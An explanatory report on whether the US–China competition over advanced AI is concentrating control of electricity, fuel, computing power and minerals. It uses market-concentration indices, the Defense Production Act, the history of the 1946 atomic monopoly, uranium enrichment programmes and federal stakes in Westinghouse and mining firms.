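# Control of energy, fuel, computing power and minerals in the competition over advanced AI

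## What is claimed, what the resources are, and how control is measured

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI), the kind behind today's large language models, depends on physical resources. Companies train and run the models on thousands of specialised chips, housed in data centres that need electricity. Generating that electricity takes fuel or, for solar and wind power, a good deal of metal. Every step also requires mined and refined minerals. Governments and companies now compete for four of these inputs: electricity, fuel, minerals and computing power, or "compute", which covers both the chips and the data centres. Five technology companies now spend more on capital projects than the world invests in producing oil and gas, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

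The United States and China are the main rivals. People disagree about whether their contest is centralising control of the four resources, and whether the public can still hold those in control to account. Centralisation here means a fall in the number of people or bodies able to decide who gets a resource. Growth alone does not cause it, since an industry can double in size while the number of people deciding stays the same.

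### From ore to data centre

The IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront of the energy and economic policy agenda* describes the steps that follow mining for rare earths, a family of metals used in strong magnets. Plants crush and mill the ore, concentrate the useful minerals, separate the mixture into individual oxides, turn the oxides into metal, and make the metal into alloys and magnets. Separation is the central technical step in this process. "Refining" is the general term for making mined material pure enough for industry. Some metals have no mines of their own. Producers recover gallium, which chipmakers need, as a by-product of processing aluminium ore.

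Nelson (2025), in *RARE/EARTH*, a lecture at the Institute for Advanced Study, listed gallium, germanium and indium among the metals in AI chips, and put the copper in one large data centre at over a thousand tons. Van de Graaf (2025), in *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race*, cites IEA estimates that data centres will use more than half a million tonnes of copper and 75,000 tonnes of silicon in 2030. They would then account for up to 2% of world demand for either material, and more than a tenth of the demand for gallium. AI would thus make up a small share of demand for most of the metals it needs, which bears on any claim that competition over AI has concentrated their supply. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) attributes about 75% of the 2025 growth in demand for key energy minerals to the energy sector, which includes batteries, grids and solar panels.

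Making the chip takes several separate industries. Nvidia, a US company, designs most of the processors, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of them. A single Dutch firm, ASML, supplies the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Three firms make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor, and the IEA expects the current shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory into a working unit. Chipmakers also need helium, and they were affected when the 2026 war in the Middle East disrupted production in Qatar, the largest exporter.

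The IEA expects data centres' electricity use worldwide to rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 1.5% of world demand, to about 950 in 2030, or about 3%. In 2025, consumption grew 17% across all data centres and 50% in those built for AI. The load is spread unevenly, and in the United States data centres may account for almost half of all growth in electricity demand by 2030. These forecasts deserve some caution because the highest published estimate for 2030 is nearly seven times the lowest (Van de Graaf).

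New electricity supply takes longer to arrive than new demand. A typical new US generator waits about five years for a grid connection, up from less than two in 2008, according to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figure cited by Akimitsu (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*. Some data centre developers therefore plan to generate power from gas on their own sites. The IEA calculates that, for a reliable supply, they must build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre needs. They must also wait for turbines, orders for which rose 70% in 2025.

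Natural gas is the largest source of American electricity. Nuclear reactors run on uranium that must be mined, converted and enriched, and three countries hold around 70% of the world's conversion and enrichment capacity, according to the IEA. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries burn no fuel, but they contain refined silicon, rare earths, lithium and graphite, so a switch away from fuel still depends on refining.

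How much a sole supplier can hurt a buyer by raising its price depends on the product's share of the buyer's costs. Akimitsu states the rule as an elasticity. If an input accounts for a share θ of a product's unit cost C, a 1% rise in the input's price p raises C by θ% (∂ln C/∂ln p = θ). If a metal makes up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, doubling its price adds about 0.1% to that cost, but cutting off the metal stops production. The IEA estimates that tripling the price of rare earths would add just 0.1% to the cost of a car, yet some carmakers halted production after China put export controls on rare earths in April 2025. A mineral supplier's power therefore comes mostly from being able to refuse to sell. Electricity is a partial exception because it is the largest running cost of an AI model, though still a small part of the total cost once hardware is included.

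### Why rivalry might concentrate control, and why it might spread it

The argument for expecting centralisation is that a government that believes it is in a race wants speed and secure supply, and pursuing either leaves decisions to fewer people. Public hearings, competitive tenders and lawsuits take time, and the quickest way to secure supply is to deal with a few large firms or for the government to take powers and shares itself.

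The AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the large technology firms, argues that the idea of a US–China arms race brings American AI firms state patronage and lets them present calls for accountability as harmful to the national interest, until the firms become too strategically important to fail. It reports that the arms-race argument featured in campaigns against a federal data-protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and an AI accountability bill. This is good evidence that the argument was used, but weaker evidence that it decided any of the outcomes, since bills to regulate technology companies stall in Congress for other reasons too. The institute also reports that export restrictions closed a large market to Nvidia and Oracle, and that both companies objected.

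Rivalry could just as well increase the number of suppliers. A country that fears being cut off has a reason to pay for a second source, and so do its rivals. The European Commission has announced €20 billion for "gigafactories", computing centres meant to house a hundred thousand AI chips. Public finance commitments for critical minerals reached $65 billion in 2025, more than four times the 2023 figure, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment put critical mineral security at risk* (2026). China is the largest supplier of refined rare earths, but its share fell from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025, and the IEA projects 70% by 2035 if planned projects open on schedule.

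Rare earths are the exception so far. For the other minerals the IEA tracks, the top refining country's average share rose from 70% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Mines have attracted money more readily than refineries, which cost 20% to over 150% more to build outside the dominant country and about 50% more to run. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, concludes that diversifying mines alone could shift dependence on China further down the supply chain without reducing it. The IEA also finds that governments have paid out considerably less public money than they have promised.

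The two expectations concern different things, so both could come true at once. If many governments each financed a refinery, the world would have more suppliers, but within each country a minister and two or three favoured companies might make decisions that many firms and regulators used to share. Similarly, a dozen nations could each own the infrastructure for what Nvidia named "sovereign AI", a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data and workforce, and all still depend on Nvidia for the chips.

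### Ownership, command and dependence

A resource can be controlled through ownership, command or others' dependence. Ownership means holding the asset, as when a government buys shares in a mine. Command means being able to order or license the use of things that belong to someone else, as when an official can compel a private power plant to stay open. Dependence means being the supplier that others cannot replace.

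The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that lopsided trade gives the less dependent country political leverage over the other. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman revived the idea in 2019 under the name "weaponized interdependence". They argued that a state with jurisdiction over a central point in a network can deny adversaries access (the chokepoint effect) and gather information from what passes through (the panopticon effect). Nelson and Akimitsu both apply this work to the AI supply chain.

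In practice, these kinds of control combine. A country may have many refineries under separate owners, none of which can dictate terms to a foreign buyer. Once the government requires an export licence for every shipment, it can use the refiners' combined market share to put pressure on foreign buyers.

Democratic accountability is the public's ability to learn what power-holders do, to contest it before an independent body, and to remove or penalise them. Any of these can fail while the others hold. Van de Graaf points out that companies publish little about how much electricity, water or minerals their data centres use. A regulator that does not know how much power customers need cannot fairly divide the cost of a new power line among them. Contesting decisions and penalising the people who make them is hardest when control comes from one country's dependence on another. An American manufacturer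 that loses its supply of gallium cannot challenge a foreign ministry's refusal in an American court, and American voters cannot remove the minister. Nelson asked whether accountability could run "from algorithm to mine", but at present no single court or regulator has jurisdiction over the whole supply chain.

Concentration may also weaken accountability over time. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argued in 2017 that a firm that dominates its market has the means and good reason to seek political influence, which it can then use to protect its position.

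### One index for the whole chain

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage market share. A single supplier scores 100² = 10,000, four equal suppliers score 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a market of very many small suppliers scores near zero. US competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800.

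China, for example, accounted for about 91% of the world's rare-earth separation and refining in 2024, according to an IEA estimate reported in the encyclopedia article *Rare-earth industry in China*. Squaring that share gives 8,281 of the possible 10,000 points. The other 9% adds only 81 points if one country holds all of it, or 9 if nine countries hold 1% each. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score, here about 1.2. China's contribution drops to 7,225 at the newer share of 85%, and would be 4,900 at the 70% projected for 2035. Another IEA text from 2026 still puts China's share above 90%, so the exact figures overstate how certain the recent fall is.

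Akimitsu, an economist at the State University of New York, has used this scale to score every layer of the AI supply chain for which market shares exist. The shares come from official statistics where there are any (the US Geological Survey for mine output and reserves) and otherwise from industry bodies, market trackers and one online platform. Small suppliers that a source reports only as a group count toward the market total, but Akimitsu does not square their combined share, so each score is a lower bound. Akimitsu labels each figure as measured, derived, modelled or proxy, according to how directly it was observed. The values are the latest available in July 2026.

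| Layer | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms together) | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (three firms together) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 |
| Cobalt refining | 79% (China) | 6,241 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 |
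| Graphite processing | 93% (China) | 8,649 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

Concentration scores are lowest for the models themselves, the part of the supply chain that the public sees, and far higher for chips and metals. Akimitsu concludes that the most concentrated layers are in foreign or state hands, beyond the reach of American merger review, so governments compete for them with export controls and subsidies instead. Electricity gets no score because it is limited by the wait for a grid connection, which market share does not measure. Assessing control over electricity therefore requires asking who decides the order of connection.

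Within minerals, the study follows the same metals from the ground to the refinery:

| Mineral | HHI of reserves | HHI of mining | HHI of refining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 |
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 |

Concentration rises at each step for all four. China has 1.3% of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79% of the world's cobalt. Akimitsu concludes that investment created this chokepoint, which geology does not explain, and that policy could create an alternative. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all once produced gallium but stopped when cheaper Chinese gallium became available. Gallium's concentration score was already 9,401 in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released, so the present race over AI cannot have created that near-monopoly, however governments have since used it.

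The refining scores for graphite, cobalt and rare earths count only China, since each is exactly the square of China's share (93² = 8,649, for instance), while the mining scores include several countries. The figures also mix years, using 2024 for most of the refining and 2025 for the mining. Neither problem changes the result. Leaving out the other refiners makes refining look less concentrated than it is, and at China's 2025 share of 85%, rare-earth refining still scores at least 7,225, against 5,054 for mining. If China's share does fall to 70%, it will contribute 4,900 to the refining score, which is less than the current mining score.

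A larger difficulty is that a country's share may be split among many owners. ASML's 10,000 describes one company. The 9,804 for gallium covers all the plants in one country, whoever owns them, and buyers face a single decision-maker only if the state chooses to act as one, as China did when it put gallium under export licensing in 2023. The choice of unit can also reverse the conclusion about whether a market is concentrated. Leading AI models score around 490, which is very competitive, when counted by the organisations that develop them, but about 5,539 when counted by those organisations' home countries, though the second figure is provisional and based on 23 models from part of a year.

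Some of the inputs are also rough estimates. The shares of model use come from one routing service, OpenRouter, and cloud revenue serves as a proxy for installed computing capacity. Akimitsu acknowledges both limitations, as well as competition economists' warning that a high share does not prove an ability to raise prices.

### The Defense Production Act

An index of market shares does not measure a government's power to direct companies. A hundred private refineries of equal size would score 100, close to the bottom of the scale, even if one official could tell all of them whom to serve first. In the United States, the main statute that gives the President such powers over industry is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Congress let four of its original seven sets of powers expire in 1953, including the powers to requisition property and to cap prices and wages, according to the budget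 watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Three instruments in the surviving parts of the act matter here.

The first power is the priority order under Title I of the Defense Production Act, which lets the President require a company to accept federal contracts and fill them ahead of its other work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Congress has expanded this power since 1950 by broadening the definition of "national defense" and designating energy a strategic and critical material to which Title I applies, according to testimony for the same research service by Levin (2025).

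Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government finance production. On 22 October 2026, President Trump determined that petroleum production and refining are essential to national defence, which allowed federal funding for oil projects, pipelines and fuel storage, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. The law firm Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) notes that the determination authorises purchases, commitments and financial support, and waives some of the statute's requirements. It followed a jump in fuel prices after the US and Israeli attack on Iran. Presidents of both parties have used the Act for the pandemic, clean energy and minerals, so its use on an energy project does not prove that AI was the reason.

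The Act also allows companies that would normally compete to meet and plan production together, with the government's approval. Trump invoked this provision for munitions in June 2026. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* quotes a defence official who wanted the "collective wisdom of all the assembled companies". Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* reports that firms may collaborate in ways that the authorities might otherwise consider anti-competitive. Ownership does not change, but the companies jointly make decisions that they previously made separately.

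Congress keeps a check on the Act because most of its powers expire unless lawmakers renew them. They lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. Before the petroleum determination, the last extension recorded in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) ran to 30 September 2026. Trump was still invoking the financing power three weeks after that date. The provision for agreements among firms has no expiry date, so Congress would have to pass a new law to end it. A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the expiring powers by five years. It would also bar the President from using the priority powers to control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market for more than a year, though the President could extend this by up to 180 days by reporting to Congress that national defence requires it.

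## Nuclear fuel: the government monopoly of 1946 and the supply for reactors today

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President direct companies but leaves them in private hands. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* had gone much further with nuclear energy, making the government sole owner of the country's bomb-grade material and of nearly every plant that could make it. No other American law comes so close to a full state takeover of a strategic technology's inputs. The army had built the first atomic bombs in the secret wartime Manhattan Project. The 1946 act moved the project's plants, materials and patents to a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission, led by five commissioners whom the President appointed with the Senate's consent.

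### What the commission owned, licensed and kept secret

The act treated uranium differently before and after processing. "Fissionable material" meant plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotope uranium-235, and anything else the commission judged able to release large amounts of energy through a chain reaction. The commission owned all of it within US jurisdiction, including any produced later, though a laboratory could hold some with permission. The commission also owned every plant that produced the material, except research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. Companies could run the government's plants under contract, subject to frequent inspection. Anyone else who produced fissionable material faced up to five years in prison. The maximum rose to twenty years for someone who meant to help a foreign nation, and to death for someone who meant to injure the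 United States.

Uranium ore could stay in private hands, but once it left the ground nobody could sell, ship or export it without a licence from the commission. The commission could offer miners guaranteed prices, and it could requisition ore or take land that contained it. An owner who thought the compensation too low received half of it and could sue for more. The government therefore controlled ore mainly through its legal powers over private owners, whereas it controlled enriched uranium by owning it. According to figures reported by Time, in 1956 the commission had one uranium-processing plant, in Utah, and private firms had eleven. Judged by the number of owners, ore processing would have looked fairly competitive, but all twelve plants depended on the commission's permission to trade.

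The commission also controlled information. The act defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, unless the commission decided that publication was safe. Information about civilian power stations was therefore secret by default. Contractors could not give anyone access to restricted data until the Federal Bureau of Investigation had investigated that person's character, associations and loyalty. Congress cancelled patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for producing fissionable material, and compensated their owners.

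Producing the material took a great deal of electricity. In August 1945, its peak month, the wartime enrichment complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used about 200 million kilowatt-hours, or 0.9% of the roughly 22,700 million generated nationally, according to the records Cameron Reed checked for *Kilowatts to Kilotons*. Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer in charge of the Manhattan District, wrote in 1987 that the complex had used a seventh of the electricity generated in the United States, and an official Energy Department history repeats the mistake. Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of the regional supplier, the Tennessee Valley Authority, since Oak Ridge could draw about an eighth of that authority's capacity.

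The share rose much higher in the 1950s, when the government added enrichment plants at Paducah, Kentucky, and Piketon, Ohio. By 1957 the commission used 6.7% of all US electrical power, according to a passage from Richard Rhodes's history *Dark Sun* quoted in a reader's notes. That figure covers the whole commission, so the enrichment plants' share must have been somewhat lower. Rhodes adds that building the new production complexes took 34% of a year's US output of stainless steel and more than 11% of its nickel. By 1955 the commission's capital investment exceeded that of General Motors, US Steel, DuPont and three other industrial companies combined. By comparison, the IEA estimates that data centres used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025.

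### What Congress could see and the public could not

Congress gave oversight of the commission to a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. It had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from each chamber belonging to the same party. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The committee could compel witnesses to testify, demand documents and hire its own experts, and every bill on atomic energy went to it. This was generous access for an outside body, given how closely the government guarded atomic secrets.

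The committee had less power to block decisions than to monitor them. The President set the quantity of fissionable material to be made each year, and weapons production needed his consent. The act gave the committee no veto over either decision, so members who objected had to persuade both houses to change the law or withhold money. Congress kept some control over civilian uses, since the commission could not license one until Congress had been in session for ninety days after receiving a report on its likely social, economic and international effects.

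Voters had much less information. The commission reported to Congress twice a year, but it did not disclose the full size of the uranium industry until it released figures for 1956, when the industry processed three million tons of ore. Congress could also let the commission account for part of its spending with only its own certificate. Courts could review the commission's decisions under ordinary administrative law, but a citizen can hardly challenge a decision without knowing the facts behind it. Accountability therefore depended on eighteen legislators, and the public had little way to judge how well they did the job.

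There were serious arguments for this arrangement. Publishing the output of the enrichment plants would have helped a rival estimate the size of the American arsenal, and a small committee with full access could question officials in ways that were impossible in an open hearing. But the same secrecy covered civilian power, where the military case for it was weaker.

### From ownership to regulation

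Congress loosened the monopoly in stages, starting with reactors. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private companies build and own reactors under licence, but kept all "special nuclear material", the new name for fissionable material, in government ownership. The prospect of commercial nuclear power prompted the change. According to the Department of Energy's *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*, the debate of the 1950s was about what role the government should play in encouraging it.

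A utility could now own a reactor but not the fuel inside it. Congress changed this in 1964 by repealing the section on government ownership. Private ownership suited an industry preparing to order commercial reactors, because a company that owns its fuel can trade it and borrow against it. The government gave up little power, because a provision of the 1964 law, reproduced by CustomsMobile, states that nothing in the law diminishes the commission's existing authority to regulate the material or the plants that make and use it.

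The government kept control of enrichment for much longer. The commission's diffusion plants produced virtually all the enriched uranium made outside the communist world for about three decades. By the mid-1970s more capacity seemed necessary, and electricity for the existing plants was becoming more expensive as coal prices rose. The Ford administration backed a plan for a private consortium led by the engineering company Bechtel to build the next plant, but the consortium never built it. *The Fateful Choice in Uranium Enrichment* covered the dispute over the plan at the time. Congress created a government corporation to run enrichment in 1992, and the government sold it to private investors in 1998. The motives for the sale were largely commercial, since European enrichers were by then competing for the same customers.

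The corporation's successor, Centrus Energy, no longer has a large plant. The only large commercial enrichment plant in the United States, at Eunice, New Mexico, belongs to Urenco, a European company. Over half a century, regulation replaced government ownership as the main form of control over America's reactor fuel, and the country came to depend heavily on foreign suppliers.

### How enrichment works and who does it

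Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that most reactors need, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235. Plants first turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride. The old diffusion plants forced this gas through porous barriers, which the slightly lighter molecules containing uranium-235 cross more easily. Modern plants use far less electricity and spin the gas in centrifuges, where the heavier molecules drift outward. One centrifuge separates very little, so operators connect many in a "cascade", each passing slightly richer gas to the next.

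Most American reactors run on low-enriched uranium (LEU), which contains about 3% to 5% uranium-235. Many advanced designs now under development need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains between 5% and 19.75%. Richer fuel allows a smaller core and longer periods between refuelling. HALEU's upper limit is just below 20%, the level at which regulators class uranium as highly enriched and treat it as a greater weapons risk.

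The industry measures enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which combine the amount of uranium with the difficulty of the separation. Let p, f and t be the fractions of uranium-235 in the product, the natural feed and the depleted waste, called tails. Conservation of mass means that a kilogram of product requires F = (p − t)/(f − t) kilograms of feed and leaves F − 1 kilograms of tails. The work needed is

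SWU = V(p) + (F − 1)V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)].

With tails of 0.25%, a kilogram of ordinary fuel enriched to 4.5% takes about 9.4 kilograms of natural uranium and 7 separative work units (SWU). A kilogram of HALEU enriched to 19.75% takes about 43 kilograms and 41 SWU, nearly six times the enrichment work.

American utilities bought about 15.2 million separative work units (SWU) of uranium enrichment in 2024, roughly 80% of it from foreign suppliers, according to Power Magazine's *DOE Issues $2.7B Orders to Scale Domestic Nuclear LEU and HALEU Enrichment*. The article elsewhere puts the imported share at about two-thirds, perhaps because Urenco, a foreign company, enriches uranium in the United States. It puts Russia's share of the world's enrichment capacity at 40% to 45%. Squaring that share gives 1,600 to 2,025 points on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) for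 Russia alone, and the other suppliers would add more. The American threshold for high concentration is 1,800.

Congress banned imports of Russian enriched uranium in May 2024. The ban takes full effect in 2028 and ends in December 2040. Washington is using this control by command to end its dependence on a supplier that could one day refuse to sell. For a few years, the ban will also make the remaining suppliers harder to replace. Urenco is adding about 700,000 SWU a year of capacity at Eunice by 2027, which is less than 5% of what American utilities bought in 2024.

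HALEU is scarcer still. Only Russia and China can make it on a commercial scale, according to the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, as cited in Rigzone's *US DOE Awards $2.7B for Uranium Enrichment in Nuclear Power Push*. The sole American source is a demonstration cascade at Piketon, which the Energy Department owns and Centrus operates. It has produced about 900 kilograms. At 41 SWU per kilogram, that took at most about 37,000 SWU, less than 1% of what Urenco's plant can do in a year. The United States has plenty of separating capacity relative to the amount of HALEU made so far, but it lacks plants equipped and licensed to enrich uranium that far (Urenco's licence stops at 10%). Enrichers hesitate to invest in such plants without orders from reactor developers, who hesitate to build reactors without a fuel supply.

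### Rationed fuel and federal money

Since the Energy Department owns the only American source of HALEU, it decides who gets the fuel. It makes conditional commitments to developers, and in August 2025 a second round of these promised material to three companies for reactor research and testing. The department is in much the same position as the old commission, which distributed government-owned material to applicants. Congress set some of the rules for the commission's choices in the 1946 statute, which required it to support widespread independent research and refuse applicants who could not meet safety standards. Developers today have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the department, because they cannot yet buy HALEU from another American producer.

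The department is also paying for new suppliers. In January 2026 it announced orders worth $2.7 billion over ten years, split equally among three companies. Six companies had signed contracts that allowed them to bid. The three chosen are paid as they meet milestones, according to the announcement reproduced in BIC Magazine's *U.S. Department of Energy awards $2.7 billion to restore American uranium enrichment*. A fourth company, Global Laser Enrichment, received $28 million to keep developing a new enrichment technology.

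| Company | Fuel | New federal order | Position in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urenco | LEU, up to 10% | none | runs the only large commercial plant |
| Centrus | HALEU | $900 million | operates the department's demonstration cascade |
| General Matter | HALEU | $900 million | to establish new capacity |
| Orano | LEU | $900 million | to establish new capacity |

Centrus signed its contract by early July 2026, and options could raise its value to $1.07 billion, according to TechNews' *Centrus 獲美國能源部 9 億美元合約，HALEU 邁向商業化生產* (2026). If all three funded projects succeed, the United States will go from one large commercial enricher to four. That would be decentralisation in the strict sense, because a reactor owner refused by one company could turn to another. Until then, all three newcomers depend on one customer, the Department of Energy, which can withhold payment if they miss their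 targets. This gives the department considerable power over them, but it also protects taxpayers from paying for plants that never open.

Private contracts may eventually reduce the department's control over HALEU. Centrus agreed in June 2026 to supply Oklo, a reactor developer, with fuel for up to five reactors from 2029, according to World Nuclear News' *Centrus, Oklo HALEU agreement to support reactor deployment* (2026). Another developer, Antares, will help finance the expansion by paying Centrus in advance for deliveries that begin by the end of the decade. World Nuclear News' *Antares, Centrus sign multi-year HALEU contract* (2026) reports that Antares wants the fuel for uses including space and national security missions. Both contracts depend on capacity that Centrus has not yet built.

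AI explains only a little of this programme. In its announcement, the department cites energy security, jobs and reduced reliance on foreign suppliers, and promises fuel for the country's 94 existing commercial reactors as well as new ones. The existing reactors would need a replacement for Russian uranium even without AI data centres. Power Magazine also traces the effort through the Biden administration and both Trump administrations, so it began before the current surge in data-centre demand. AI is a more likely motive for the HALEU effort, because developers of advanced reactors, such as Oklo, hope to sell electricity to data centres, but the Antares contract shows that other buyers want the same fuel.

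### The Westinghouse arrangement

The US government has also negotiated a financial interest in a reactor company, Westinghouse, which designs the AP1000, a large reactor that the Trump administration wants to build many of. Two Canadian firms, the uranium producer Cameco and the investment group Brookfield, have jointly owned Westinghouse since buying it in November 2023. On 28 October 2025 they announced a partnership with the government to build at least $80 billion of new Westinghouse reactors (Brookfield, *At least $80 billion to construct new Westinghouse nuclear power reactors*, 2025). The government is to arrange financing and help with permits.

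In return the government receives a "participation interest", which, unlike the shares it has bought in mining companies, pays out only under certain conditions. The interest takes effect once the government has made a final investment decision and signed definitive agreements to complete at least $80 billion of reactors. The government is then entitled to 20% of Westinghouse's cash distributions above $17.5 billion, according to Engineering News' *Cameco shares surge on US nuclear partnership*.

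The government may also require Westinghouse to hold an initial public offering (IPO) if the government's interest has vested by January 2029 and the IPO is expected to value the company at $30 billion or more. The interest would then become a five-year warrant, a right to acquire shares. According to the companies' statement on Business Wire, the warrant would cover shares worth 20% of the amount by which Westinghouse's public value exceeds $17.5 billion. At a public value of $30 billion, the government could acquire $2.5 billion of shares, about 8% of the company. At $60 billion, it could acquire $8.5 billion, or 14%.

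Every additional billion dollars of value above the threshold would add $200 million to the government's claim. Cameco's chief executive, Tim Gitzel, said in World Nuclear News' *Brookfield, Cameco team with US government for AP1000 deployment* that federal participation "creates the right incentives" for the government to use all its tools, which the companies' statement lists as "financial, regulatory, policy and diplomatic". The regulatory tools are the troubling ones, because the government would profit from one reactor company while setting the rules for its competitors. This conflict of interest is limited, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has already licensed the AP1000 design, but the government would still have plenty of room to favour the company when choosing sites and arranging loans. However, if taxpayers will carry much of the risk of building reactors, it is reasonable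 for them to share in the profit.

At the end of September 2026 the United States and South Korea announced a framework under which Korea would invest $120 billion to help finance up to eight reactors on federal sites. Six would be AP1000s and up to two would be Korean reactors based on Westinghouse technology. Cameco described the terms as non-binding. It also listed the completion of definitive agreements under the October 2025 partnership among the conditions still to be met, so the government still had no vested interest almost a year after that partnership was announced. If the Korean money were spread evenly over the eight reactors, about $90 billion would go to the AP1000s, more than the $80 billion threshold. Korea might also buy a stake in Westinghouse, which would give another government a financial interest in the company.

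Westinghouse's owners have meanwhile begun pursuing a stock-market listing of their own accord. The company confidentially submitted a draft registration for an IPO in July 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Cameco announces IPO plan for Westinghouse* (2026). A listing would help outsiders value the government's arrangement, because public companies must publish audited accounts and disclose material contracts.

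AI is a larger part of the case for the new reactors than for the enrichment programme, but it is still one reason among several. Engineering News reports that the reactors are meant to supply the American grid, "including data centre and AI-related energy demand". An executive order of May 2025 set out the administration's wider goal of raising nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. Large reactors take many years to build, so technology companies that want nuclear power this decade have turned to contracts with existing plants. Cameco (2026) told investors in its third-quarter results that AI and data centres "may provide additional upside", but that its investment case did not depend on any single source of demand. It pointed instead to existing reactors, life extensions, restarts, committed new reactors, energy security and the need to replace declining supply. Cameco's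 caution deserves some weight because a uranium company has good reason to emphasise the AI boom to its shareholders.

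## The United States government as a shareholder in mines

The federal government's interest in Westinghouse is still conditional, but it already owns shares in mining companies. Since January 2025 the Trump administration has bought or negotiated stakes in companies that produce, or hope to produce, rare earths, lithium, zinc and other minerals. It did so partly to protect new mines from Chinese competition, but the purchases have also given a few officials a say over which companies survive.

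### From grants and loans to shares

The government was financing mines through grants, loans and loan guarantees well before it owned parts of them. *Growing U.S. Public Financing for Minerals Projects* (Barrios, 2025) counted 48 projects that had received federal support over three years and 36 more that were awaiting a decision, worth over $19.2 billion in all. If a mine prospers, a grant earns taxpayers nothing and an ordinary loan earns them only interest. Shares rise in value with the company, though they can also become worthless.

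Lenders sometimes ask for warrants to buy shares at a set price, and the Department of Energy says its loan programme did so with Tesla in 2010. In 2025 the department renegotiated a loan to Lithium Americas, which is developing the Thacker Pass mine in Nevada in a joint venture with General Motors. The new terms gave the government warrants for 5% of the company at one cent a share, plus 5% of the joint venture. Officials also pressed General Motors during the talks to give the government control over parts of the project, according to a source in the Reuters report *Trump wants piece of company in charge of America's biggest lithium mine*.

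By June 2026 the Trump administration was converting federal grants into shares in mineral and semiconductor companies, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pivots to buying stakes in critical sectors*. It has also continued to award ordinary grants, and in 2026 the Energy Department chose seven projects for a $500 million grant programme, according to KSL's *California company awarded $100M to develop critical mineral facility*.

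The most useful count of the stakes is a deal tracker that the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, compiles from public sources. The tracker put federal investment in critical minerals at about $10 billion between January 2025 and the end of June 2026. The July 2026 edition of the Council's *Washington's Growing Portfolio* listed $26.7 billion in 30 deals across all sectors, including a stake in the chipmaker Intel. By November the total was $30.3 billion in 48 deals, according to Hillman in *Washington's Growing Portfolio*. The 18 extra deals therefore averaged only about $200 million each, compared with $890 million for the first 30. These are announced sums, and companies often receive the money only as they meet milestones.

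### MP Materials and the $110 price floor

MP Materials, which runs the Mountain Pass mine in California, is the only US mining company producing rare earths, according to Kannan, Handler and Lange (2025), in *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership*. On 9 July 2025 the company signed an agreement with the Department of Defense that combined shares, a loan, a guaranteed price and guaranteed customers.

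The Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock, which it can convert into ordinary shares at $30.03 each, according to the company announcement reprinted by Magnetics Magazine. That is about 13.3 million shares. The Pentagon also received a warrant to buy more shares at the same initial price. The widely quoted stake of 15% assumes that it converts all its preferred stock and exercises the whole warrant, as Mining Weekly (2025) explains. Reaching 15% would therefore cost the Pentagon more than $400 million.

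The price guarantee covers neodymium-praseodymium (NdPr), the rare-earth material used in strong magnets. In its filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), MP Materials (2025) describes a quarterly payment for each kilogram it produces. The guaranteed minimum is $110 per kilogram for ten years. If the market price is P, the Pentagon pays

payment per kilogram = 110 − P, when P is below 110.

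At a market price of $60 per kilogram, the Pentagon pays MP Materials $50 per kilogram, or $50 million for every thousand tonnes. If Chinese producers pushed the price down to $40, the payment would rise to $70. MP Materials would still receive $110, so a price cut could no longer bankrupt it, but the Pentagon would pay another $20 million per thousand tonnes. The guarantee covers material the company stockpiles as well as material it sells. The government shares in the gains when prices are high.

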